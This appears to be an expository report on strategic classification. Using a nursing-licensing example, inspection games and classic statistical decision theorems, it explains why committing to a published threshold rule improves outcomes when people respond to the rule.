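# Committing to a classification rule when people respond to it: how the best rule is found and what form it takes

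## The problem and the terms it needs

Classification means sorting people or things into categories, and institutions often do it by a fixed rule. A lender turns a credit score into a yes or a no, a tax office decides which returns to audit, and a college admits applicants whose test results clear a bar. The usual way to build such a rule is to collect past cases, find out who repaid or who cheated, and pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on people like them. This assumes that the next people will be like the last ones. Strategic classification drops that assumption, because people who know the rule, or have a fair idea of it, adjust to it. *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* (Penn and Patty) gives the example of a student who studies for a test because she expects a high score to help her get into a good college. Research on the subject spans economics, political science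 and computer science, where Podimata (2025) surveys it in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*.

A body that licenses workers in some trade might set a test and announce which scores earn a certificate, after which workers decide whether to train. Nursing in the United States follows roughly this sequence. On 6 December 2022 NCSBN, the organisation of the state nursing regulators, voted to keep its passing standards for exams from 1 April 2023, and it published the decision two days later (NCSBN, 2022). It reviews the standards every three years. The next evaluation was scheduled for December 2025, with the resulting standards taking effect on 1 April 2026 (NCSBN, 2025), so candidates again had some months' notice. In 2022 the board relied on expert panels of nurses, who followed a formal standard-setting procedure, and on national surveys of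 the profession. That kind of evidence bears on what a safe beginner must be able to do. Strategic classification adds the separate question of how many candidates would prepare properly if the passing standard changed.

The designer is the party that announces the rule. Other writers call it the institution, the learner, the adjudicator or the principal. The designer wants to detect a behaviour called compliance, which for the licensing body means training.

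### The order of moves

Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty, political scientists at Emory University, set out the sequence most exactly. In the model of Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, events run in six steps, told here for a single worker:

1. The worker learns privately what training would cost.
2. The designer announces a rule and commits to it.
3. Knowing the cost and the rule, the worker trains or does not.
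4. The test yields a score, which depends partly on what the worker did and partly on luck.
5. The designer applies the announced rule to the score and grants or refuses the certificate.
6. Both sides collect their payoffs. The worker gets the value of the outcome, less the cost of any training. The designer gets an amount that depends on whether the worker had trained and whether the worker holds a certificate.

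This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and in public, and the other responds after seeing that move. The designer observes only the score, not the worker's cost or behaviour, but knows how costs vary across the population and how scores are distributed for trained and untrained workers. Since the cost stays private, swapping steps 1 and 2 would change nothing else.

Step 5 matters because by the time the scores arrive, every worker has already trained or not, and the designer may wish it had announced a different rule. Commitment means that it applies the announced rule anyway. In a no-commitment equilibrium, the rule is the designer's best reply to the share of workers who train, and that share is the workers' best reply to the rule. Coate and Loury (1993) model job discrimination this way in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Workers first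 decide whether to invest in skills, employers then choose a standard based on their beliefs about the workers, and in equilibrium those beliefs must be correct. The value of moving first is the difference between the designer's payoffs with and without commitment.

### Scores, rules and error rates

The following numbers, from an example by Penn and Patty, illustrate the definitions. Their example has no story, so the licensing setting is added here. A certificate is worth 4 units more to a worker than a refusal. The cost of training varies across workers, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Test scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for workers who have not trained and 1 for workers who have.

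Penn and Patty write the cost distribution as Normal(1/2, 1/2). The second number is best read as the standard deviation, although in their stated notation it is the variance. They report that 16% of this population has a cost of zero or less, which is true only if the standard deviation is 1/2. If the variance were 1/2, the share would be 24%.

The score is the noisy number the designer sees. A score of 1 is average for a trained worker, and about one in six untrained workers will match or beat it by luck.

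The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score indicates training. It is how likely that score is from a trained worker divided by how likely it is from an untrained one. In the training example, the ratio at score *s* is *e* to the power *s* − 0.5, so a score of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely from a trained worker as from an untrained one, while a score of 0 is only 0.6 times as likely. The ratio rises with the score, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of compliance. This property is called the monotone likelihood ratio. Penn and Patty assume it, which is a real restriction because it would fail on a test where most of the very highest marks came from people who had bought the answers.

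A rule assigns each score a probability of reward. "Certify everyone who scores 0 or more" is a rule, and so is "certify half of those who score between 0 and 1, and nobody else". A positive threshold rule rewards scores above a cut, as nearly all real examinations do. A negative threshold rule rewards scores below a cut. A two-cut rule rewards either the scores between two cuts or the scores outside them.

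Two rates describe how any rule affects the people who face it. The true positive rate is the chance of reward for someone who complied, and the false positive rate is the chance of reward for someone who did not. The incentive gap is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or how much complying raises a person's chance of reward. The figures for a few rules in the training example are below.

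| Rule: certify... | Chance if trained | Chance if untrained | Incentive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| scores of 0 or more | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| scores of 1.5 or more | 30.9% | 6.7% | 24.2 points |
| scores from 0 to 1.5 | 53.3% | 43.3% | 10.0 points |
| scores of 0 or less | 15.9% | 50.0% | −34.1 points |

The last row shows that the gap can be negative. Under that rule, training hurts a worker's chances.

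### The worker's choice

What a worker does with these rates follows from comparing two expected payoffs. Write *r*₁ for the value of a certificate, *r*₀ for the value of a refusal (which may be a penalty) and *c* for the worker's own cost of training. TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates. A worker who trains can expect

TPR × *r*₁ + (1 − TPR) × *r*₀ − *c*

and a worker who does not train can expect

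FPR × *r*₁ + (1 − FPR) × *r*₀.

Subtract the second line from the first, and what remains is (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × (TPR − FPR) − *c*. With *r* for the difference *r*₁ − *r*₀, the worker trains when

*c* ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR),

that is, when the private cost is at most *r* times the incentive gap.

A worker's incentive to train therefore depends on the gap, the difference training makes to the chance of being certified, multiplied by what is at stake, and not on the level of the pass rate. A rule that certifies everybody and a rule that certifies nobody both have a gap of zero, so neither gives a worker any reason to train.

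The base rate is the share of people who comply. If *F*(*x*) is the share of the population whose cost is *x* or less, then the condition for one worker gives the figure for all of them:

base rate = *F*(*r* × incentive gap).

Under the rule that certifies scores of 0 or more, the gap is 0.341, and 4 times that is 1.365. A worker whose cost is 1 therefore trains, and a worker whose cost is 1.5 does not. In all, 95.8% of the population have costs at or below 1.365 and train. The share is this high because the certificate is worth eight times the average cost of training.

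If the rule gave no incentive, the base rate would be *F*(0), or 15.9%. The workers who would still train have negative costs, perhaps because they like the work or will use the skill elsewhere. Penn and Patty (2023), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, call such behaviour "sincere", meaning that the prospect of classification does not influence it. Coate and Loury exclude it by assuming that nobody's cost is below zero, and in their labour market no one invests when the gap is zero.

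The compliance condition is common in this literature. Coate and Loury's workers invest when the cost is at most the value of the better job times the amount by which investing raises their chance of getting it. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) derives the corresponding condition for crime. An adjudicator commits to a rule for finding people guilty on noisy evidence, and a person stays honest when offending raises the chance of a guilty verdict by more than the net gain from the crime divided by the penalty. The paper calls this increase the disincentive. It is again the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with crime as the behaviour to detect.

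Once we know the base rate, we can fill in the confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what they did and what they received. A true positive is a trained worker with a certificate, and a false negative is a trained worker without one. A false positive is an untrained worker with a certificate, and a true negative is an untrained worker without one. Here are the cells for 10,000 applicants under two of the rules above.

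| | Certify 0 or more | Certify 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 8,062 | 2,545 |
| False negatives | 1,520 | 5,703 |
| False positives | 209 | 117 |
| True negatives | 209 | 1,635 |

The two columns describe different populations. Suppose the licensing body has been using a cut at 0 and wants fewer untrained people in the trade. About 420 in 10,000 of its present applicants are untrained, and it calculates that a cut at 1.5 would pass 6.7% of them, or 28 people. But the higher cut also reduces the incentive gap from 34.1 points to 24.2, which lowers the base rate from 95.8% to 82.5%. About 1,750 in 10,000 applicants are now untrained, and 117 of them pass, four times the forecast. The body estimated the test's performance correctly, but it treated the base rate as fixed when it depends partly on the rule.

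A quota is a ceiling on the share of people who may receive the reward, such as a fixed number of places on a course. In the same table, the cut at 0 certifies 8,271 people in 10,000, which would exceed a quota of one half, while the cut at 1.5 certifies 2,662 and would stay within it.

These calculations depend on a response model, the designer's assumption about how people react to a rule. The model used so far makes the strong assumption that every worker knows the rule exactly, knows how scores behave, and trains whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Podimata notes that most of the literature assumes people respond optimally in this way, though people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them. The designer must also know the value of the certificate and how costs vary among workers.

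### Changing the behaviour or changing the score

The response model must also specify what a response can change. A worker may learn the trade, which raises the test score by raising the skill it measures, or memorise last year's questions, which raises the score but leaves the skill unchanged. The second response is called manipulation, or gaming, which means changing one's score or features without changing what the designer wants to detect. Podimata contrasts the student who spends more time studying with the one who switches schools to get a better class rank. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, calls the case where true behaviour responds "outcome performativity" and the case where only the data respond "data performativity". Classical strategic classification dealt with the latter, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026)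 is among the recent papers that relax its assumption that a person's true label stays fixed. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) includes both an improvement action, which raises the true attribute along with the visible features, and a gaming action, which raises only the features. The designer usually cannot tell the two apart. In the model of *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), for example, the classifier's input is the result of an action, not the action itself. The form of the best rule depends on this distinction, because if people can change only their scores, the number who deserve the reward is fixed and the designer only has to identify them, but if they can change what they do, the rule also affects that number.

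## Who moves first, and what commitment is worth

If the licensing body wants only to certify trained workers and refuse untrained ones, it measures success by accuracy, the share of applicants it sorts correctly. In the training example, accuracy can be as low as 16% or as high as 85% with the same test and the same workers. It depends on whether the body accounts for the workers' response when it sets the cut, and whether it can keep to the cut afterwards.

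Start with a base rate *p* that no rule can change. The most accurate rule then certifies every worker who is more likely than not to have trained. By Bayes' rule, that means the odds of training before the test, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, must come to at least 1. The ratio in the training example is *e* to the power *s* − 0.5, so

cut = 0.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

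When half the workers are trained, the cut is 0.5, midway between the average scores of trained and untrained workers. The cut rises as training becomes rarer, because a high score is then more likely to be luck.

### Three ways to set the cut

Suppose the certificate is new. Before launching it, the body surveys the trade and finds that 15.9% of workers have trained, all of whom would do so without any reward. The formula gives a cut of 2.17, and the body expects an accuracy of 84.8%, slightly more than the 84.1% it would get by refusing everybody. Once launched, the certificate is worth 4 units. A trained worker has a 12.1% chance of passing and an untrained one a 1.5% chance, and this gap of 10.6 points leads more workers to train, raising the base rate to 44.0%. Of 10,000 applicants, 4,405 have trained, but 3,870 of those fail because the cut is so high, and accuracy is 60.5%.

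The body might notice this and refit, applying the formula to the new base rate. If the body refits and every worker reconsiders each year, the result is as follows.

| Year | Base rate the body fits to | Cut | Accuracy it expects | Base rate that follows | Accuracy it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.17 | 84.8% | 44.0% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 0.74 | 69.6% | 97.6% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 97.6% | −3.22 | 97.6% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
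| 4 | 16.0% | 2.16 | 84.7% | 44.5% | 60.1% |

In year 3 the body sees that nearly everyone trained last time, so it certifies nearly everyone, and nobody has a reason to train. By year 4 it is almost back where it began. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and accuracy averages about 46%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each applicant.

The formula would return only one cut unchanged, −0.63. At that cut 75.7% of workers train, and −0.63 is the most accurate cut for a population in which 75.7% have trained. This is the no-commitment equilibrium, and its accuracy is 78.2%. Workers and the body would also reach it if they chose simultaneously and each correctly guessed the other's choice. Yearly refitting does not lead there, because near this point an error of 0.01 in the cut becomes an error of about 0.03 in the opposite direction a year later. If only a fifth of workers reconsider between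 refits, however, the swings die out, and after eight refits the base rate is within one percentage point of 75.7%.

### The gain from commitment

Now let the body announce a cut, keep to it, and take the response into account from the start. The most accurate positive threshold rule has its cut at −0.26. It induces 91.1% of workers to train and sorts 85.2% of applicants correctly, 7 points more than the no-commitment equilibrium. (How a designer finds this cut is the subject of a later section.)

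A designer who can commit never does worse than in the no-commitment equilibrium, because it can always announce the equilibrium rule. If it announces the equilibrium cut of −0.63, workers respond as they did before, so 75.7% train and accuracy is again 78.2%. It can also announce a different rule if that does better.

By committing, the body can usually do strictly better. A cut of −0.63 is already the best one for the existing base rate, so moving it slightly in either direction adds almost no sorting errors. Moving it up also widens the incentive gap, which persuades more workers to train. At this cut the body sorts 95% of trained workers correctly but only 26% of untrained ones, so accuracy rises as more workers train. Raising the cut to −0.53 lifts the base rate to 80.9% and accuracy to 81.5%.

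A designer who chooses a rule after seeing the scores will always favor higher ones, since they are stronger evidence of training. Rewarding low scores therefore requires committing to the rule in advance. Penn and Patty find that the most accurate rule of this kind, a negative threshold rule, is 87% accurate in this example because it discourages almost all training. Whether that is desirable depends on the designer's objective.

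Once the scores come in, the body has a reason to lower its announced cut of −0.26. By then 91.1% of applicants have trained, so anyone scoring above −1.83 is more likely than not to have trained. A worker just below the announced cut has trained with probability 83%, but the rule refuses that worker a certificate. Of 10,000 applicants, 1,248 score between −1.83 and −0.26, and 925 of them are trained. If the body quietly moved its cut to −1.83 at this stage, accuracy would rise from 85.2% to 91.2%.

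Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan beforehand but not when the time comes to carry it out. Each refusal is a mistake on its own, but the prospect of refusal made most of these workers train. If workers expected the body to give way and apply −1.83, only 22.7% of them would train and accuracy would fall to 25.2%.

Machine learning makes the same distinction in different terms. A predictive model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Penn and Patty take this notion from work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better, given how each would change the data. The cut at −0.63 is stable, so a body using it could study its own records for years and find no reason to change. A body using −0.26 would see in its records that it was refusing hundreds of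 people who deserved certificates, and an analyst who treated the base rate as fixed would recommend a lower cut. So the ordinary practice of checking a rule against the data it generates tends to undo a committed rule.

### Employers who cannot lead

Coate and Loury show what can happen when nobody can commit. Employers in their model set an easier hiring standard for a group they believe is more qualified, and several different beliefs about a group may each lead its workers to invest exactly as much as the belief assumes. The belief that nobody is qualified is always one of these, because employers who hold it promote nobody, and no worker in the model invests without a reward. That belief would be false in the training example, where 15.9% of workers train regardless of reward.

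When there are several equilibria, two groups of workers who start out identical can end up in different ones. If employers have a poor opinion of one group, they hold it to a harsh standard, so few of its members invest and the poor opinion turns out to be correct. Coate and Loury use the refitting process to find which of these beliefs would survive small errors. In each round, employers set a standard from their current belief, observe how many workers invest, and update. A belief is stable if a small error shrinks from one round to the next. This happens when a one-point error in the belief, through its effect on the standard, changes investment by less than one point. The low-investment outcome can last if the belief behind it is stable.

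Workers and employers would both prefer the high-investment equilibrium, because workers are more likely to get the better job and employers have a more qualified pool to draw on. But no employer can bring it about alone, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, and one firm's announcement of a fairer standard barely changes what they expect. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or government would have to step in. Government has trouble doing so directly, since it sees whom a firm promotes but not the impressions on which the firm acted. In their example, an outsider would face the same problem in judging whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard. The value of commitment in the training example therefore depends on there being one certificate and one body that grants it.

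### Inspectors who can

The idea that announcing a test in advance can improve behaviour is older than strategic classification. In an inspection game, an inspector with few inspections faces an inspectee with a motive to break the rules. Researchers have used these games to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In 1966 Michael Maschler studied a version in which the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, now called inspector leadership. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their handbook survey *Inspection games*, treat it as a natural fit for inspection problems. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, points out that the roles are hard to reverse, because an inspectee has a duty to act legally and can hardly announce an intention to violate.

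A small case of von Stengel's game, with two periods and one inspection, shows the gain. If a violation goes undetected, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it is detected, the inspectee loses 1 and the inspector loses 1/2, because inspection has still failed to deter it. If there is no violation, both get zero.

Without commitment, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/3 and the inspectee violates in that period with probability 2/3. If the inspectee violated less often, the inspector would rather save the inspection for later. The inspector loses 2/3 on average and the inspectee gains 1/3.

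Now suppose the inspector commits to the same probability of 1/3. The inspectee is indifferent between violating at once and waiting, and in the leadership equilibrium it waits. (A probability slightly above 1/3 would make waiting strictly better.) One time in three, the inspection happens early and the inspectee violates safely in the second period. Otherwise, the inspectee still faces the threat of an inspection and acts legally to the end. The inspector's expected loss halves to 1/3, and the inspectee still gets 1/3. Von Stengel proves the general version for any number of periods and inspections: the inspector gains by committing to the same schedule it would use without commitment, and the inspectee acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

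The licensing body has to change its cutoff to benefit from commitment, whereas this inspector changes only the order of events. In both cases, a designer that cannot commit needs some bad behaviour to keep its own conduct rational, and a public commitment removes that need. The licensing problem also has noisy evidence, which brings it closer to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), where the inspector can raise false alarms. The inspector tells the inspectee its procedures in advance, and under reasonable assumptions the inspectee again behaves legally.

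### Speed and the order of moves

According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), one side can move first by adapting slowly as well as by announcing its choice. The paper drops the assumption that people respond instantly to a new rule and lets both sides adapt at their own pace. Suppose spammers redesign their emails once a week. If a filter stays in place for months, the spammers do best by finding whatever gets past it, so its designer in effect leads. If the designer retrains the filter every couple of hours, a spammer who gets past today's version gains nothing by tomorrow. Spammers then do better to choose emails with the retrained filter in mind, so they lead and the designer follows.

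Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of a similar case, in which ride-sharing drivers logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

Their theorems make the pattern precise when the difference in speed is large enough. A designer who updates more slowly than people adapt can reach the rule that is best for a leader. The designer tries a rule, waits for behaviour to settle, records the loss, then tries a slightly different rule and moves in the direction that reduced the loss. This doesn't require knowing people's costs, but the loss after people respond must be a convex function of the rule. The method is also slow, because the guaranteed average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving the guarantee takes sixteen times as many rounds, which a platform can manage but the American nursing regulators,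 who review their passing standards every three years, cannot.

Surprisingly, both sides can do better when people move first. In one example from the paper, the designer uses linear regression to predict an outcome from a person's features, and people can shift their features by up to a distance *B* to look better, without changing the outcome. The true relationship has strength 1 and *B* is 2. If the designer moves first, people shift by the full 2, the designer's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.40, and people raise their predictions by 0.40. If people move first, they shift by only 1, because they know that a larger shift would make the designer put less weight on the features. The designer's loss is then only 0.25, and people raise their predictions by 0.50. If *B* is 1 or less, the order of moves makes no difference.

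The regression has no intercept, and a designer with one could subtract a shift that everybody makes. But Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression, a standard classification method, in a setting where only the people who deserve a negative label shift their features. They prove that neither side does worse there when people lead. In simulations of that model with *B* at 2, both sides clearly preferred people to lead when the share of deserving people was 10% or 50%, and the two orders gave the same results at 90%.

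This is consistent with the argument that a designer gains by committing, which compares leading only with the no-commitment equilibrium. Following a party that has committed itself can be better than either, but the training example has no such party. Zrnic and colleagues treat the population as one player whose combined action moves the designer's rule, which suits drivers who log off together. One worker among thousands does not move the cut by training, so no worker has a reason to train or hold back in order to influence next year's standard. A licensing body that refits much faster than workers reconsider would therefore end up at −0.63, with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 85.2% if it leads.

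### Keeping the rule secret

Some designers prefer to keep their rule secret because people cannot game a rule they do not know. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, test this idea when applicants arrive one at a time and can change their features but not the classification they deserve, while the designer is still learning which rule to use. If the designer hides the current rule, applicants rely on past ones, as students do when universities publish last year's admission cut-offs. Each applicant responds to a weighted average of earlier rules, with the weight shrinking by a factor γ for each step back in time. Applicants therefore respond almost only to the latest rule when γ is near 0, and to roughly the plain average of all past rules when γ is near 1.

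Secrecy increases the number of mistakes the designer may have to make in the worst case. Depending on the circumstances, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by a factor called *k*-in, which is the number of different true records an applicant could start from and still end up presenting the same one. Shao and colleagues give an algorithm whose mistakes grow by no more than roughly the product of the two factors.

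That count matters when the designer refuses an altered record. In the usual model, applicants who cannot reach a favourable result leave their records alone, so the designer knows that a refused record is genuine and can learn from it. Applicants who are guessing at the rule may alter their records and still fail, and the designer then cannot tell which of the *k*-in possible originals lies behind the record it sees. Shao and colleagues show that even with a public rule, the worst case grows by a factor of *k*-in if applicants with no hope of success may alter their records anyway.

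These bounds are for the worst sequence of applicants and for designers who do not randomise, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes once people had responded to it. They do not show that keeping a rule secret always leads to more mistakes. They also concern a designer who is still learning. A designer who already knew the perfect rule and always used it would make no mistakes in either case, because applicants who relied on past rules would be responding to that same rule.

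The same is true in the training example. If the licensing body hides a cut of −0.26 but applies it every year, workers learn it from results, so hiding it changes nothing. Secrecy helps only if the body departs from the rule workers expect, and only until they find out. The report later discusses what happens when people only partly know the rule.

### What holds a designer to its rule

Publishing the rule is the first step, because people cannot hold a body to a rule they have not seen. The nursing regulators publish a standard months before it takes effect. Publication is not enough for a random rule, because any single outcome is consistent with almost any probability. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a roulette wheel or a similar device whose odds others can verify.

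The law is better at stopping a body from being stricter than its published rule than from being more lenient. An applicant who passed the published mark and was still refused has an obvious complaint. But in the training example the body is tempted to be lenient, and the applicants it would let in have no reason to complain. Leniency harms next year's employers and clients, who face a less trained workforce and are unlikely to trace it to a grading decision.

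Automation can strengthen or undermine commitment. Software that applies a fixed cutoff strengthens it by making no exceptions for applicants who just miss. But a designer who installs software that retrains itself on the latest results gives up commitment, perhaps without noticing, because the software switches to whatever rule is best after people have responded.

Reputation can take the place of a formal guarantee if workers can see how the body behaved. Suppose that after one breach they never believe an announcement again, which leaves the body in the no-commitment equilibrium permanently. By moving the cut to −1.83 after the test, the body gains 6 points of accuracy once but loses 7 points in every later year. Keeping the promise is better if the body gives next year's accuracy more than about 46% of the weight it gives this year's, though a director about to retire may give it less.

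A designer may also have its own reasons to stay strict. In *Dynamic Monitoring*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study a principal who uses records of past infractions to decide when and how closely to watch people, and who collects new records only by watching. To get better data, the principal sometimes watches when current evidence alone would not justify the effort. People know this and commit fewer infractions in equilibrium. Che and colleagues also find that a principal who considers only the present gets no value from its historical data.

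An outside observer can look for commitment by checking how many of the people right at the cutoff are qualified. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn show that an employer who maximises its payoff after seeing the evidence hires an applicant when the probability that the applicant is qualified reaches a fixed ratio. This ratio is the loss from a bad hire divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a good one. If a bad hire costs 2 and a good one brings 1, the ratio is two thirds. For a designer who cares only about accuracy, it is one half. So if a licensing body that cares only about accuracy has not committed to a rule, about half the workers right at its cutoff should have trained, compared with 83% if it had committed to a cutoff of −0.26.

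Two things make this difficult. First, the body would need to know whether the people it refused had trained, but refused applicants often drop out of the records. Second, an uncommitted body would produce the same 83% if it considered a false certificate 4.8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the figure is evidence of commitment only if we know the designer's objective from another source.

Changes in a rule over time are better evidence of whether its designer is committed. An uncommitted designer adjusts the cutoff to the base rate, so the cutoff drops after a year in which many people trained, and it may drop between the announcement and the grading. An uncommitted designer also uses all the evidence it has, while a committed one may deliberately ignore some. In the model of Jung and colleagues, as Patty and Penn describe it, the rule that minimises crime ignores a defendant's group,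 even though group membership is informative about guilt. An adjudicator who decided each case afresh would find it hard to ignore that information.

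## Why the best rule is usually a threshold

The most accurate positive threshold rule in the training example has its cut at −0.26, but a rule of some other shape might do better. The licensing body could certify one middle band of scores, certify several separate bands, or hold a lottery among borderline candidates, and there are too many possible rules to check one by one. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, statisticians worked out why a single cut is enough when the population stays the same. Their theorems need one more step to cover a population that responds to the rule.

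### Deciding one score at a time

Suppose that a share *p* of workers have trained and that no rule can change this. Write *g*₁(*s*) for how common the score *s* is among trained workers, *g*₀(*s*) for how common it is among untrained ones, and δ(*s*) for the chance that the rule rewards it. The accuracy of the rule is then

(1 − *p*) + the sum over all scores of δ(*s*) × [*p* × *g*₁(*s*) − (1 − *p*) × *g*₀(*s*)].

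For a continuous score, the sum is an integral. The first term, 1 − *p*, is the accuracy of refusing everybody. The bracket is the accuracy the body gains by certifying the people who score *s* instead of refusing them, which classifies the trained ones correctly and the untrained ones incorrectly.

The rule's decision at one score doesn't affect the term for any other score, so the body can decide one score at a time. It should certify wherever the bracket is positive, that is, wherever the likelihood ratio *g*₁(*s*)/*g*₀(*s*) is above (1 − *p*)/*p*, as in the Bayes formula used earlier for refitting. A lottery cannot help, because the term is largest at δ(*s*) = 1 when the bracket is positive and at δ(*s*) = 0 when it is negative.

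Weighing the two errors differently changes only where the cut falls. If half the workers have trained, a body that considers a false certificate four times as bad as a wrongful refusal would raise the cut from 0.5 to 1.89.

### The best use of a limited false positive rate

A designer who does not know the base rate, or will not say how bad each kind of error is, cannot use this formula. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) addresses a problem that requires neither. A licensing body, for example, would limit the share of untrained workers it certifies, then try to certify as many trained workers as possible within that limit.

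Lehmann (1959), in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, compares choosing which scores to certify to shopping on a limited budget, where the buyer ranks goods by value per dollar. Certifying a score uses up some of the allowed false positive rate and adds to the true positive rate. The likelihood ratio corresponds to value per dollar, so the body should start with the scores that have the highest ratio and continue until it reaches the allowed rate. If the test gives only whole marks, the body may reach that limit partway through the people with a given mark, and it then needs a lottery among them. In the training example no single score has a positive probability, so this problem does not arise.

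Suppose the body distrusts very high marks and certifies scores from 1 to 2. This rule certifies 13.6% of untrained workers and 34.1% of trained ones. A cut at 1.10 has the same false positive rate, 13.6%. Switching to the cut drops the scores between 1 and 1.10 and adds those above 2. Each range contains 2.3% of untrained workers, but the dropped range contains only 3.9% of trained workers, while the added range contains 15.9%. The true positive rate therefore rises from 34.1% to 46.1%.

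The general proof makes every such exchange at once. Let δ be a rule that rewards scores whose likelihood ratio is above some constant *k* and refuses those below it, and let δ* be any other rule whose false positive rate is no higher. For each score, consider the product

[δ(*s*) − δ*(*s*)] × [*g*₁(*s*) − *k* × *g*₀(*s*)].

Where δ is more generous than δ*, it must be giving some chance of reward, so the likelihood ratio there is at least *k* and neither factor is negative. Where δ is less generous, it must be withholding some chance of reward, so the ratio is at most *k* and neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum over all scores. Rearranging the sum gives

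TPR(δ) − TPR(δ*) ≥ *k* × [FPR(δ) − FPR(δ*)].

The right side is at least zero because the false positive rate of δ* is no higher than that of δ. So δ certifies at least as many trained workers as δ*. Lehmann also proves the converse, that any rule with the highest true positive rate under the ceiling must take this form, except possibly at scores where the ratio is exactly *k*.

Reversing every inequality in the proof gives the rule with the lowest true positive rate for a given false positive rate. That rule rewards the scores with the lowest likelihood ratios. It may be useful to a designer whose rule changes people's behaviour, though not to a statistician choosing a test.

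### From the likelihood ratio to the score

So far the cutoff has been on the likelihood ratio, but a licensing body announces a pass mark on the score. The two are equivalent when the ratio rises with the score (the monotone likelihood ratio property). In the training example, the ratio exceeds *k* exactly when the score exceeds 0.5 + ln *k*.

Without that property, the same reasoning can produce a rule that isn't a threshold on the score. Suppose trained workers still average 1 on the test but now have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, while untrained workers have the same scores as before. A score of 3 is now about 17 times as likely from an untrained worker as from a trained one, because trained workers almost never score so far from their average. If half the workers have trained, the most accurate rule certifies scores from 0.38 to 2.29. This rule still applies a cutoff to the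 likelihood ratio, but the scores that pass it form a band with an upper limit as well as a lower one.

### Skill that comes in degrees

In the example, a worker is either trained or not, but most tests measure something that varies continuously. Let θ be a worker's skill, defined as the average score the worker would get over many attempts. The body now assigns a loss to certifying a worker of each skill level and a loss to refusing one, instead of counting errors. The rule that minimises expected loss could in principle depend on how skill varies among the applicants.

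*The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) studies monotone rules, under which a higher score never leads to a lower decision. With two possible decisions, a monotone rule is a positive threshold rule, perhaps with a lottery exactly at the cut. The paper assumes that the likelihood ratio between any two skill levels rises with the score. It proves that when the number of possible decisions is finite, the monotone rules are essentially complete, meaning that for any other rule there is a monotone one whose expected loss is no higher at any skill level. It then extends the theory to infinitely many decisions.

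The result holds for a wide range of losses. With two decisions, Lehmann's condition is that refusing has a lower loss than certifying for workers below some skill level θ₀, and a higher loss for workers above it. The losses can otherwise take any shape. With several ordered decisions, such as fail, pass and distinction, the usual condition applies the same requirement to each neighbouring pair of decisions.

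Lehmann's proof starts from any rule and finds the cut that certifies the same share of borderline workers, those whose skill is exactly θ₀. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this cut certifies at least as many workers as the original rule at every skill level above θ₀. By the reversed lemma, it certifies no more than the original rule at every level below θ₀. The table compares a band with its matching cut when θ₀ is 0.5 and scores have a standard deviation of 1.

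| Worker's skill | Chance if the body certifies 0.5 to 2.5 | Chance if the body certifies 0.56 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 (borderline) | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 92.5% |

The cut is at least as good in every row, so the body can choose it without knowing how many applicants belong in each row.

Essential completeness guarantees only that, for any rule, some monotone rule is no worse. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1976) prove a stronger result in *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications*. They assume that the likelihood ratio is strictly increasing and that, for each skill level, the loss falls to a lowest point and then rises as the decision moves from one end of the scale to the other. Each decision must also be a "point of increase" or "point of decrease" for some skill level, which roughly means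 that the loss cannot be flat around that decision at every level. Under these conditions, they take any rule that is not monotone and construct a unique monotone rule that is strictly better. The same monotone rule is better for every loss of this kind, so a designer can reject the original rule before deciding how much each mistake matters. Penn cites this theorem as the source of the threshold rules familiar in strategic classification.

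### What the theorems leave out

These results hold for any mixture of applicants, but they apply only to comparisons where the mixture is the same under both rules, and the mixture changes when a licensing body switches rules.

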